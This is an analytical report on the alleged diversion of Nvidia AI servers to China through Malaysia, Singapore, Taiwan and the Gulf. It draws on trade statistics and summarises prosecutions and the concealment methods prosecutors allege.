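Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan are a rough guide to the following months. They totaled RM60.47 billion from January to May 2025, up 40.3 percent (The Star, 2025). That is about RM12.1 billion a month. Imports fell to RM9.86 billion in June, according to Malaysia's trade promotion agency, MATRADE (*Prestasi Perdagangan Malaysia Jun 2025*, 2025), but recovered to RM12.81 billion in August (MATRADE, *Prestasi Perdagangan Malaysia Ogos 2025*, 2025).

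The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin, December 2025* (2026) gives a full-year total of RM145.1 billion. Subtracting the first five months leaves an average of RM12.1 billion a month for June to December, the same as in January to May. Trade with Taiwan therefore stayed at its new level, although these totals also include chips for Malaysia's packaging plants and everything else Taiwan sells there.

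Taiwan's exports to the world continued to climb in 2026, rising 44.2 percent to $574.3 billion from January to August. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of that total, or about $192 billion (Chatterjee, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*, 2026). Exports set a monthly record of $96.76 billion in October (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). A billion dollars of diverted servers would barely show in these totals.

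Much of the trade also runs the other way. Malaysia's exports to Taiwan grew by 88 percent over six months, according to *馬來西亞對台出口半年飆增88% 官方看好台灣AI供應鏈* (何, 2026). Malaysian factories supply parts of the same AI supply chain, so the country is not only a transit point.

### The mirror comparison

A proper test would compare Taiwan's exports of AI hardware with Malaysia's and Singapore's imports, and then compare what those two countries sent to China and Hong Kong with what arrived there. The table shows what published summaries provide for 2024, in billions of dollars. Taiwan's figure comes from the GPU series that TrendForce cites, and the others come from the WTO's country profile *Malaysia*. A dash means that neither source gives the figure.

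| Trade | Exporter's record | Importer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Malaysia, AI hardware | 4.88 (code not stated) | 5.52 under 8471.50 and 4.28 under 8473.30, from all countries |
| Taiwan to Malaysia, all goods | – | 23.92 |
| Taiwan to Singapore | – | – |
| Malaysia to Singapore, all goods | 50.55 | – |
| Malaysia to China, all goods | 41.15 | – |
| Malaysia to Hong Kong, all goods | 19.52 | – |
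| Singapore to China and Hong Kong | – | – |

The table can't be used to calculate a mirror gap because no row gives two figures for the same goods. The WTO profile breaks down Malaysia's imports by product and by partner, but not by both together. UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, has that combined breakdown for Malaysia, Singapore, China and Hong Kong. Taiwan is not a UN member and appears there only within "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". A complete test would also need China's recorded imports from Taiwan, because China records imports by country of origin and a Taiwanese-made server re-exported from Malaysia should appear there.

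If Taiwan's $4.88 billion of GPUs left under code 8471.80, the first row implies that Malaysia recorded at least $0.96 billion of them under another code or not at all. Code 8471.80 is absent from the WTO's list of Malaysia's ten largest imports, and the tenth item is worth $3.92 billion, so Malaysia's imports under 8471.80 from all origins were below that amount. Malaysian brokers probably declared the remaining GPUs under 8471.50, the code Nvidia uses for its servers.

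Taiwan's representative in Kuala Lumpur put two-way trade between Taiwan and Malaysia in 2025 at $57.4 billion, up 32.3 percent, according to The Sun Daily's *Taiwan, Malaysia strengthen semiconductor, AI ties* (2026). Malaysia's own figures add up to RM233.0 billion, also up 32.3 percent in ringgit. Because the ringgit strengthened during 2025, an independent dollar figure should have grown faster. The representative was almost certainly quoting Malaysian data converted at the exchange rate around the end of the year, so the figure probably isn't Taiwan's side of the comparison.

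### Did the hardware arrive in Malaysia?

Capital goods imports include data centre servers and other equipment that businesses buy for their own use, so they offer an indirect check. The Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026) reported these imports for January 2026 with the change from a year earlier, and its releases for February, April and May did the same. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the 2026 values and those changes.

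| Month in 2025 | Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia ($ billion) | Malaysia's capital goods imports from all countries (RM billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.12 | 19.9 |
| February | 0.63 | 13.8 |
| March | 1.96 | – |
| April | 2.74 | 23.6 |
| May | – | 22.7 |

Taiwan's GPU exports and Malaysia's capital goods imports both fell in February and were much higher in April. Between those two months, the exports rose by $2.1 billion, or about RM9.3 billion, and the imports rose by RM9.8 billion. Three overlapping months are weak evidence, but the match suggests that Malaysian importers declared much of the hardware as equipment.

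Malaysia's imports from Taiwan alone are less reassuring. Subtracting $4.9 billion of GPUs from the $23.9 billion that Malaysia imported from Taiwan in 2024 leaves an average of about $1.6 billion a month for other goods. If that pace continued, other goods would account for $7.9 billion of the roughly $13.7 billion that Malaysia imported from Taiwan between January and May 2025. That leaves $5.8 billion for GPUs over those five months, less than the $6.45 billion of GPUs that Taiwan reported exporting to Malaysia in the first four.

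The shortfall is about 10 percent, and May's GPU exports would widen it. It runs in the same direction as the gap in Europe's trade with Central Asia after 2022. However, the estimate assumes a level for other trade and relies on a GPU series whose code is uncertain. A modest fall in Malaysia's purchases of other Taiwanese chips would produce the same shortfall.

Malaysia's counting rules could also create a shortfall without any fraud. According to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly External Trade Statistics*, the figures include goods entering or leaving free zones and customs warehouses. They exclude goods in transit or transshipment, so any such shipment that Taiwan recorded as bound for Malaysia would be missing from Malaysia's import figures. They also exclude goods for repair and, whatever their value, samples and items for testing, so a server sent abroad under one of those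 descriptions would not count as an export.

### Where did Malaysia's exports go?

The December 2025 bulletin shows that Malaysia's re-exports, which are goods that leave the country unchanged, rose 25 percent, from RM293.2 billion in 2024 to RM366.4 billion in 2025. Exports of Malaysian-made goods rose 2 percent. In April 2025, when the GPU series peaked, re-exports were 46 percent higher than a year earlier. They fell in May but were higher in July than in April.

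The bulletin does not break down re-exports by destination, but it does so for exports as a whole.

| Malaysia's exports to | 2024 (RM billion) | 2025 (RM billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 230.9 | 249.6 | +8.1% |
| United States | 198.9 | 233.1 | +17.2% |
| China | 187.8 | 188.9 | +0.6% |
| Hong Kong | 88.8 | 96.2 | +8.4% |
| Taiwan | 67.0 | 88.0 | +31.2% |
| Mexico | 18.9 | 30.1 | +59.7% |

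The United States, Taiwan and Mexico account for about two thirds of the growth in Malaysia's exports, and China and Hong Kong together account for 9 percent. Factories in Mexico assemble AI server racks, so part of the growth could be ordinary supply-chain trade. If exporters had openly declared large shipments of servers to China, Malaysia's other exports to China would have had to fall at the same time.

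But smuggling on a smaller scale could easily go unnoticed in these figures. Servers worth $1 billion would amount to about 2 percent of Malaysia's exports to China, and normal changes in electronics prices and orders can shift the total by more than that. A shipment declared for Singapore or Thailand and later diverted to China would not be counted as an export to China, because Malaysia records the country where the exporter expects the goods to be used.

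### Data centres

Malaysia is a plausible final destination for much of this hardware. Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment there in 2024, Alibaba Cloud opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, and the local conglomerate YTL is developing a 275-acre site, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). The $6.45 billion exported in early 2025 would buy about 16,000 eight-accelerator servers at $400,000 each. Including cooling, they would need roughly 200 megawatts, which a few large data centres could supply.

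Chinese demand can raise Malaysia's imports without any chips being shipped on to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Malaysian cloud data centres mainly serve Chinese clients.

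ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary imported $5.09 billion of goods in 2025, according to the data vendor TradeInt, which puts the country's total imports under heading 8471 at $17.64 billion. TradeInt's data call for caution because they imply total Malaysian imports about a tenth below the official number. If the ByteDance figure is even roughly right, one Chinese company fitting out data centres could account for a large part of the surge. A buyer with a less certain purpose could also account for a large part of it. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026).

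The data centre explanation also fits the timing. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, soon after the US tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies that could no longer import the chips had a reason to rent them in Malaysia, and smugglers had a reason to find a new route. Either would have increased Taiwan's exports at about the same time, so the figures don't distinguish between them.

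### Server assembly in Johor

Some of the hardware arrived to be built into servers. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began mass production at a rack assembly plant in the southern Malaysian state of Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Super Micro, an American server company, began shipping from new capacity in Johor at the end of 2024, which can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If each rack held just one $400,000 AI server, the plant's maximum output would be worth $2 billion a month, about as much as Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia in March 2025. But the plant may produce less than its maximum, and it also makes ordinary servers.

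The four-digit trade data do not show whether Malaysia was importing finished machines or parts for assembly. An assembly plant should import mainly boards and other components, but Taiwan exported only $61 million of computer parts to Malaysia in March 2025, about 3 percent of its computer systems exports in the same account. That suggests finished machines. However, if the surge was in 8471.80, it may have consisted of accelerator units for installation in servers, which an assembler would also import.

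If imported hardware is being assembled into servers in Malaysia, the finished servers should appear among the country's exports. *马来西亚贸易指南（2025 年）* (2025), a guide from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), ranks computers and their units fifth among Malaysia's exports. Malaysia's electronics exports to the United States were 73 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. This partly supports the assembly explanation, though the electronics figure also includes chips and other products.

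### Buying ahead of the May 2025 deadline

Heim suggested in April 2025 that the surge could be "a rush before the deadline" or hardware being processed in Malaysia before going elsewhere. The deadline came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, including Malaysia. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but Commerce did not plan to enforce it until 15 May, according to WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). Commerce abandoned the rule days before enforcement was due to begin.

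If buyers had only brought purchases forward, imports should have fallen afterwards. Capital goods imports did fall, to about 20 percent below the previous year's level in April 2026 and 18 percent below in May. Total imports from Taiwan dipped in June and November 2025 but recovered both times. Early buying probably raised the spring peak, but it cannot explain why the growth began in 2023 or why trade with Taiwan stayed high.

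A rush to order before licensing began would not show that the buyers were honest either, because a pass-through company had the same reason to order early as a data centre operator. Heim's second possibility, processing before onward shipment, could mean either lawful assembly or repacking for China.

In February 2025, before the export figures caused alarm, Malaysia's semiconductor industry rejected suggestions that chips were leaking. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that Nvidia sells AI chips only to approved vendors and vets their use in servers. "Everything is accounted for," Wong said in BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips*. Vetting the first buyer makes diversion harder, but it does not establish where a server is later.

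### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Singapore attracted suspicion more because of Nvidia's accounts than because of Singapore's own trade statistics. Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to Singapore in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That figure is based on where customers are invoiced. Multinational companies often run purchasing for several countries through a Singapore office, which pays for servers that go straight from the factory to a data centre elsewhere. According to Nvidia's annual report for that year, shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue.

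Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's annual revenue was about $130 billion, so those deliveries were worth at most about $1.3 billion, compared with $23.7 billion billed there.

The gap between $23.7 billion and $1.3 billion is therefore not a mirror gap or a measure of missing chips. If a Singapore office buys a server and the manufacturer flies it from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, Taiwan should record an export to Malaysia, and Malaysia should record an import from Taiwan. The server should not appear in Singapore's trade figures, because it never went there.

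Even $1.3 billion would buy more than 3,000 eight-accelerator servers, and the delivery figure may miss some hardware because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers. If Nvidia delivers boards to a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the manufacturer later ships the finished server to Singapore, Nvidia's own delivery took place in Taiwan.

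## Which routes through Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf are documented?

Court cases give details that national trade totals leave out, such as who ordered the servers, which company the paperwork named as the buyer and where the machines went next. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least eight cases over diverted AI accelerators since 2023, and the first became public in February 2025. Everything in the table is an allegation unless the last column records a guilty plea.

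| Case | Date of charge or plea | Goods | Value | Declared destination | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and others, Singapore | February 2025 | Servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, possibly with Nvidia chips | $390 million | Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia, then unknown | Five people and six companies charged by November 2026 |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | H100s and RTX 4090s | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | US, forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, China | Two people charged |
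| Hao Global, Houston | October 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hidden by false shipping papers | US to China | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Tampa | November 2025 | Nvidia accelerators | About $3.9 million received from China | Malaysia, Thailand | US, Malaysia or Thailand, China | Indicted |
| Liaw and others (Super Micro), New York | March 2026, widened in December 2026 | Servers with Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion | Southeast Asia | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large, one newly charged |
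| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | March 2026 | 750 servers, then 500 more | $170 million for the first order | Thailand | None; both orders failed | Three people charged |
| Flying Tiger and others, Keelung | August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | Profit of over $21.2 million | Taiwan; Japan for 56 of them | Taiwan to China directly, or through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong | Nine people indicted, another wanted |
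| Lui (Earthmade), California | October 2026 | Servers with controlled chips | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore and other countries | US, Malaysia or Singapore, China | One person charged |

The values can't be added together, because the Keelung figure is a profit and the Thai order never shipped. Some defendants' legal status has changed since prosecutors charged them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

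Three of the cases mainly involve disguised goods or buyers. In the largest, a superseding indictment added Shuwei Shao as a defendant on 8 December 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The department also reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in Houston on 10 October 2025, and that the Tampa indictment covers exports from September 2023 to November 2025.

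### Two exporters near Los Angeles

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, a suburb of Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that the company exported GPUs to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Geng and Yang founded the company shortly after the licence requirement began. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* identifies the goods as H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it is fast enough that exporting it to China has required a licence since late 2023.

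Investigators found at least 21 shipments for which ALX's US export records named shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. Exports to these countries did not need a licence at the time unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company, so ALX could ship without any official reviewing the sale. The exports were illegal only if the exporters knew, as prosecutors allege, that the goods would continue to China. Prosecutors also allege that ALX falsely labelled a December 2024 shipment containing GPUs that needed a licence for China.

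Freight forwarders move other people's cargo, so a forwarder is an unusual final customer for an AI accelerator. BIS's published list of warning signs includes a forwarder named as the final destination. But master waybills also legitimately name forwarders as the receiver, so checking for a forwarder's name alone would flag many legitimate shipments.

The published allegations don't describe the customs declarations made in Singapore and Malaysia, so it is unclear whether the forwarders imported the goods or only moved them to another plane. Either way, shipments worth tens of millions of dollars over almost three years are far too small to see in Malaysia's monthly trade totals.

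Payment records show that ALX received no money from the companies to which it had supposedly exported the chips. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Investigators also found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. The defendants entered no pleas at their first hearing in August 2025.

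Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, on 1 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He has been indicted but not convicted on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiracy to launder money.

*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports prosecutors' account of one shipment to Malaysia. They allege that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, then arranged with an associate to send them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. They also say the conspirators gave manufacturers false documents about who would use the equipment and where.

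The packing list for the 27 servers, however, described the goods accurately, so an inspector who opened the crates in Los Angeles would have found what it listed. It disclosed that the servers contained controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. There was no need to hide this on a flight to Malaysia, because the same GPUs could go there without one.

Prosecutors allege that in March 2024 one of the conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had been transshipped to a buyer based in China. If so, an official in the transit country knew about the diversion within about two months of the order, and the US charges followed two and a half years later. If this was a true transshipment, the servers may have been recorded only as US exports to Malaysia.

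Lui's payments would have looked more normal than those to ALX because the money came from Malaysia, the country the goods were sent to. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, enough for about 625 machines at the price of the 27 servers. A bank might still have asked why shipping companies were buying so many servers.

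### Singapore: from the named end user to Malaysia

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police had charged three men that February. Prosecutors later valued the transactions at $390 million.

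The main defendants are three companies known together as the Aperia Group and three of their executives. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that between November 2023 and February 2025, the executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly posed as an employee of a different company, Luxuriate Your Life, and told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. The leasing claim would have explained why a small company wanted more computing power than it could use itself.

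The servers first went to Singapore, as the sellers expected. The charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers, and no published charge alleges a false customs declaration. An import entry naming an Aperia company could have been correct in every detail that customs asks for.

The charges of November 2026 concern a domestic step, in which two more Singapore companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. Police charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global, with 41 counts, one for each transaction. They say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, which makes this a money-laundering case. Each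 count carries up to ten years in prison.

At $400,000 each, 917 servers would cost about $367 million, close to the value prosecutors gave for the whole case in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because server prices vary widely and the 2025 figure predates these charges, but it suggests that the two companies could have taken most of the hardware.

A sale between two Singapore companies leaves invoices and bank transfers but no customs record. If the buyer then exports the servers, the export declaration will name a different company from the import declaration. An analyst with every Singapore import and export declaration might see Aperia import servers and an unrelated company export servers, with no serial numbers to show they were the same machines.

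Investigators' preliminary findings were that servers from Dell and Super Micro went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam raised the possibility that they then went on to an unknown final destination, but the public record does not trace them past Malaysia. Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors brought charges over the alleged lie to the suppliers. A conviction would establish that Aperia was not the real end user, but would not require proof that the servers reached China.

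### Thailand: two orders that never shipped

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers in the names of two companies in Thailand. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English certified in writing that the servers were not destined for China or any other country subject to the stricter export rules. The conspirators paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

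The plan began to fail when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email about a compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chip manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried again with a second Thai company and another 500 servers, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user, but that sale also failed.

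In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a message to recruit companies that could "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China. The defendants were arrested or surrendered in March 2026 and are presumed innocent.

These two orders totalled 1,250 servers, more than the 917 in the Singapore charges. No server crossed a border, so the orders don't appear in US export or Thai import data. The evidence comes from the seller's files and the defendants' messages.

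### Keelung: 130 servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan

The Thai orders failed because the suppliers checked the buyer. The defendants in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, allegedly prepared for such a check. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells B300 servers only to approved buyers, who must promise not to pass them on to sanctioned customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Orders of about eight or more servers also trigger a visit to the buyer's site.

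Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese trading company, obtained approval and ordered 130 servers through the distributor Albatron Technology. It declared that it would use them itself in Taiwan. The defendants allegedly forged documents and set up a fake machine room to support this claim, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026). Prosecutors also accuse insiders of helping. They call an Nvidia manager named Chang the key figure in authorising the release of the B300s, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two former employees.

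On paper, these servers had no border to cross. They then left Taiwan by three routes, which ABC News sets out from the prosecutors' account:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Taiwan to Indonesia, then China | 50 |
| Taiwan directly to China | 16 |
| Taiwan to Japan, Hong Kong, then mainland China | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

The defendants allegedly used forged customs declarations at the Taiwanese border, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that Japan was the declared destination for the 56 servers that never left. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan, which helped with the eight servers that did travel through the country. Judged by the waybill alone, a shipment of servers from Taiwan to a Japanese company would have looked ordinary.

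Customs officers stopped the 56 servers after noticing irregularities, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*. Keelung is the only one of the five cases traced here in which a customs check at the border reportedly stopped the goods.

The seller's records and the customs records also contradicted each other. The buyer had told Super Micro and Nvidia in an end-user agreement that the servers would stay in Taiwan, but the export declaration listed Japan as the destination for 56 of them. Anyone holding both documents could have seen the contradiction without foreign trade data or an estimate of normal freight costs. But customs does not ordinarily receive the end-user agreement, and the seller does not see the buyer's later export declarations.

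Mirror statistics would have been little help in detecting these shipments. About two thirds of the servers that reached China went through Indonesia, so comparing Taiwan's trade with Malaysia and Singapore would have missed them. If importers in China declared any servers truthfully, those would probably have counted as imports from Taiwan, mixed in with a large legal trade in computers and parts.

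The profit explains why someone would build a false machine room. Prosecutors put it at over $21.2 million, according to 葉, or about $286,000 for each of the 74 servers that reached China. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) gives the profit as more than NT$600 million.

The Keelung charges resemble those brought in Singapore. Eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is accused of siphoning money from a distributor. Prosecutors are seeking the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants. The man alleged to have run Flying Tiger is still wanted.

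### Malaysia's own enforcement

Malaysia is a declared destination or a transit point in at least four of the eight prosecutions, but Malaysian prosecutors brought none of them. Part of the reason may be that Malaysia did not require a permit for exports of advanced US AI chips until July 2025, after most of the shipments in the ALX, Lui and Singapore cases. Before then, a trader who openly declared an H100 server for export to China was breaking US law but may not have broken a specific Malaysian rule.

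Malaysian authorities made a seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. A seizure lets officers compare the waybill and export declaration with the contents of the crates, including the serial numbers that the forms leave out. A manufacturer can use those numbers to identify the first buyer, which is impossible with trade statistics. In November Malaysia also opened an investigation into possible re-exports by a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

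### The Gulf: large approved sales and no prosecutions

Exporters have needed US licences to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023. In mid-2023 Washington told Nvidia that sales of its best chips to some Middle Eastern customers would need licences, and the October 2023 rule extended this to most of the region, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 an American company needed a licence to send an H100 server to Dubai, but not to a buyer in Malaysia.

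The US has since approved large sales to the Gulf. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with 18,000 GB300 chips as a first instalment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. These conditions give US officials a named user and grounds to ask later where the chips are, which they lacked for most sales to Malaysia.

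The concern about the Emirates comes from their free zones, such as Jebel Ali in Dubai. When a trading company there resells goods abroad, the inbound papers list the trader, and the outbound papers list a customer the original seller may never have heard of.

Traders have used the United Arab Emirates to supply Russia with chips. The Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group, found in customs data that the Emirates' microchip exports to Russia rose from under $2 million in 2021 to about $24 million in 2022. Those figures cover chips of every kind, and $24 million would buy only about 60 eight-accelerator servers. They are good evidence that Emirati traders re-exported chips to a sanctioned country, but not that anyone sent AI accelerators to China.

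No Gulf route appears in any of the eight prosecutions. Suspicion of one rests on weaker evidence, such as a January 2025 Reuters report in which an unnamed source said that organised smuggling had been traced to the Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore. The source may be well informed, but outsiders can't check the claim against a shipment or a company.

Prosecutions are slow, so the absence of Gulf cases doesn't show that the trade there is free of smuggling. Prosecutors charged English 29 months after the first Thai order, and Lui almost 33 months after the order for 27 servers. At that pace, charges over chips approved for the Gulf in late 2025 would appear in 2028.

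### Why smugglers chose these hubs

The licence rules are the simplest explanation for why these schemes used Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf. When they began, most sales to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand needed no US licence, so only the seller's own staff were likely to question the first leg of the journey. That is why the alleged deception started with those staff, through Aperia's claim to be the end user, English's certificates and Flying Tiger's machine room. Shipping through the Gulf would have required a licence, which would have involved BIS from the start.

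The hubs also had plenty of legitimate trade that could conceal smuggling. Malaysia was building data centres so quickly that an order for 27 servers was unremarkable. Singapore companies routinely buy hardware for use in other countries. Both have busy airports and many freight forwarders. Taiwan's advantage was its closeness to the factories, which let a domestic buyer take possession before any export declaration existed.

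Local law also gave smugglers some protection. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan built their cases on fraud, forgery and breach of trust. These charges require proof that the buyer deceived someone, so evidence that a server ended up in China would not be enough by itself.

The documented routes are a biased sample of all the routes in use. ALX and Lui shipped from Los Angeles, where exporters file records that American investigators can search. A server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur creates no such record, and the Singapore case might never have started without an anonymous tip. Routes that begin outside the United States are therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

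The November 2026 licensing rule removes much of the legal advantage of using Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, although EconoTimes notes an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule does not name Taiwan or Japan, both of which the Keelung defendants allegedly used.

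## How did smugglers disguise the goods and the buyer?

Routes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand avoided a licence application, but they worked only if nobody along the way realised that the hardware was going to China. US prosecutors allege lies about who was buying the hardware, what was in the boxes, where the boxes were going and what was still in the warehouse after they had left. The table lists the main methods and the evidence for each.

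| What was false | Method | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | A Florida property company bought accelerators | Wire transfers from China |
| The buyer | A Southeast Asian company ordered servers as if for itself | Messages about delivery sites in China |
| The goods | Warehouse workers replaced Nvidia labels with an invented brand | An undercover agent who watched them |
| The destination | Exporters falsified bills of lading | Money from China and Hong Kong |
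| The evidence for inspectors | Brokers moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers | Surveillance cameras |

Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, in Houston, and the broker Ting-Wei Sun, in New York, have pleaded guilty to their parts in these schemes. The claims about the other defendants are allegations.

### A property company that sold no property

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor LLC, as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Another defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied GPUs through an electronics company in Alabama.

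A sale from Alabama to Florida is domestic, so it needs no export licence and leaves no customs record. If Raymond was part of the conspiracy, as prosecutors say, Janford did not need to deceive Raymond's company. But using Janford as a front put an American customer on that company's books, whereas a direct order from China would have been an obvious violation.

The indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 A100s, the accelerator that preceded the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. That many A100s would fill 50 servers. Law enforcement stopped the other two exports, which consisted of 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

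The defendants allegedly falsified paperwork, wrote fake contracts and lied about the destination to get the GPUs out of the country. None of them applied for a licence. They received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, which was unusual both as income for a Florida estate agency and as payment for goods bound for Malaysia and Thailand. In the ALX Solutions case, the money also came from companies not named in the export records. Customs officers would have missed the mismatch in both cases because an export declaration doesn't record who paid.

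Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first led investigators to Janford. Ho faces the most charges, including four export violations and nine counts of money laundering, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

### Nvidia boards under an invented brand

Hsu ran Hao Global from the Houston suburb of Sugar Land. Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company, but it handled far more hardware than Janford. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the network used straw purchasers (people who buy on someone else's behalf), US warehouses and rebranding to avoid detection as it smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s, H200s and related items. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to the seizure of more than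 $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

Hsu's shipping documents allegedly described GPUs as "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that summarised remarks by Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston. An adapter is usually a cheap connecting part. "Computer servers" is much closer to the truth, and would be accurate for GPUs already installed in a server, but it doesn't indicate that the contents need a licence.

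According to CyberScoop, Hsu and Hao Global allegedly falsified bills of lading to hide the destination as well, and hardware that was supposed to be for the United States, Malaysia and Thailand went to China and Hong Kong. The money also came from China and Hong Kong, in transfers that Awesome Capital puts at more than $50 million.

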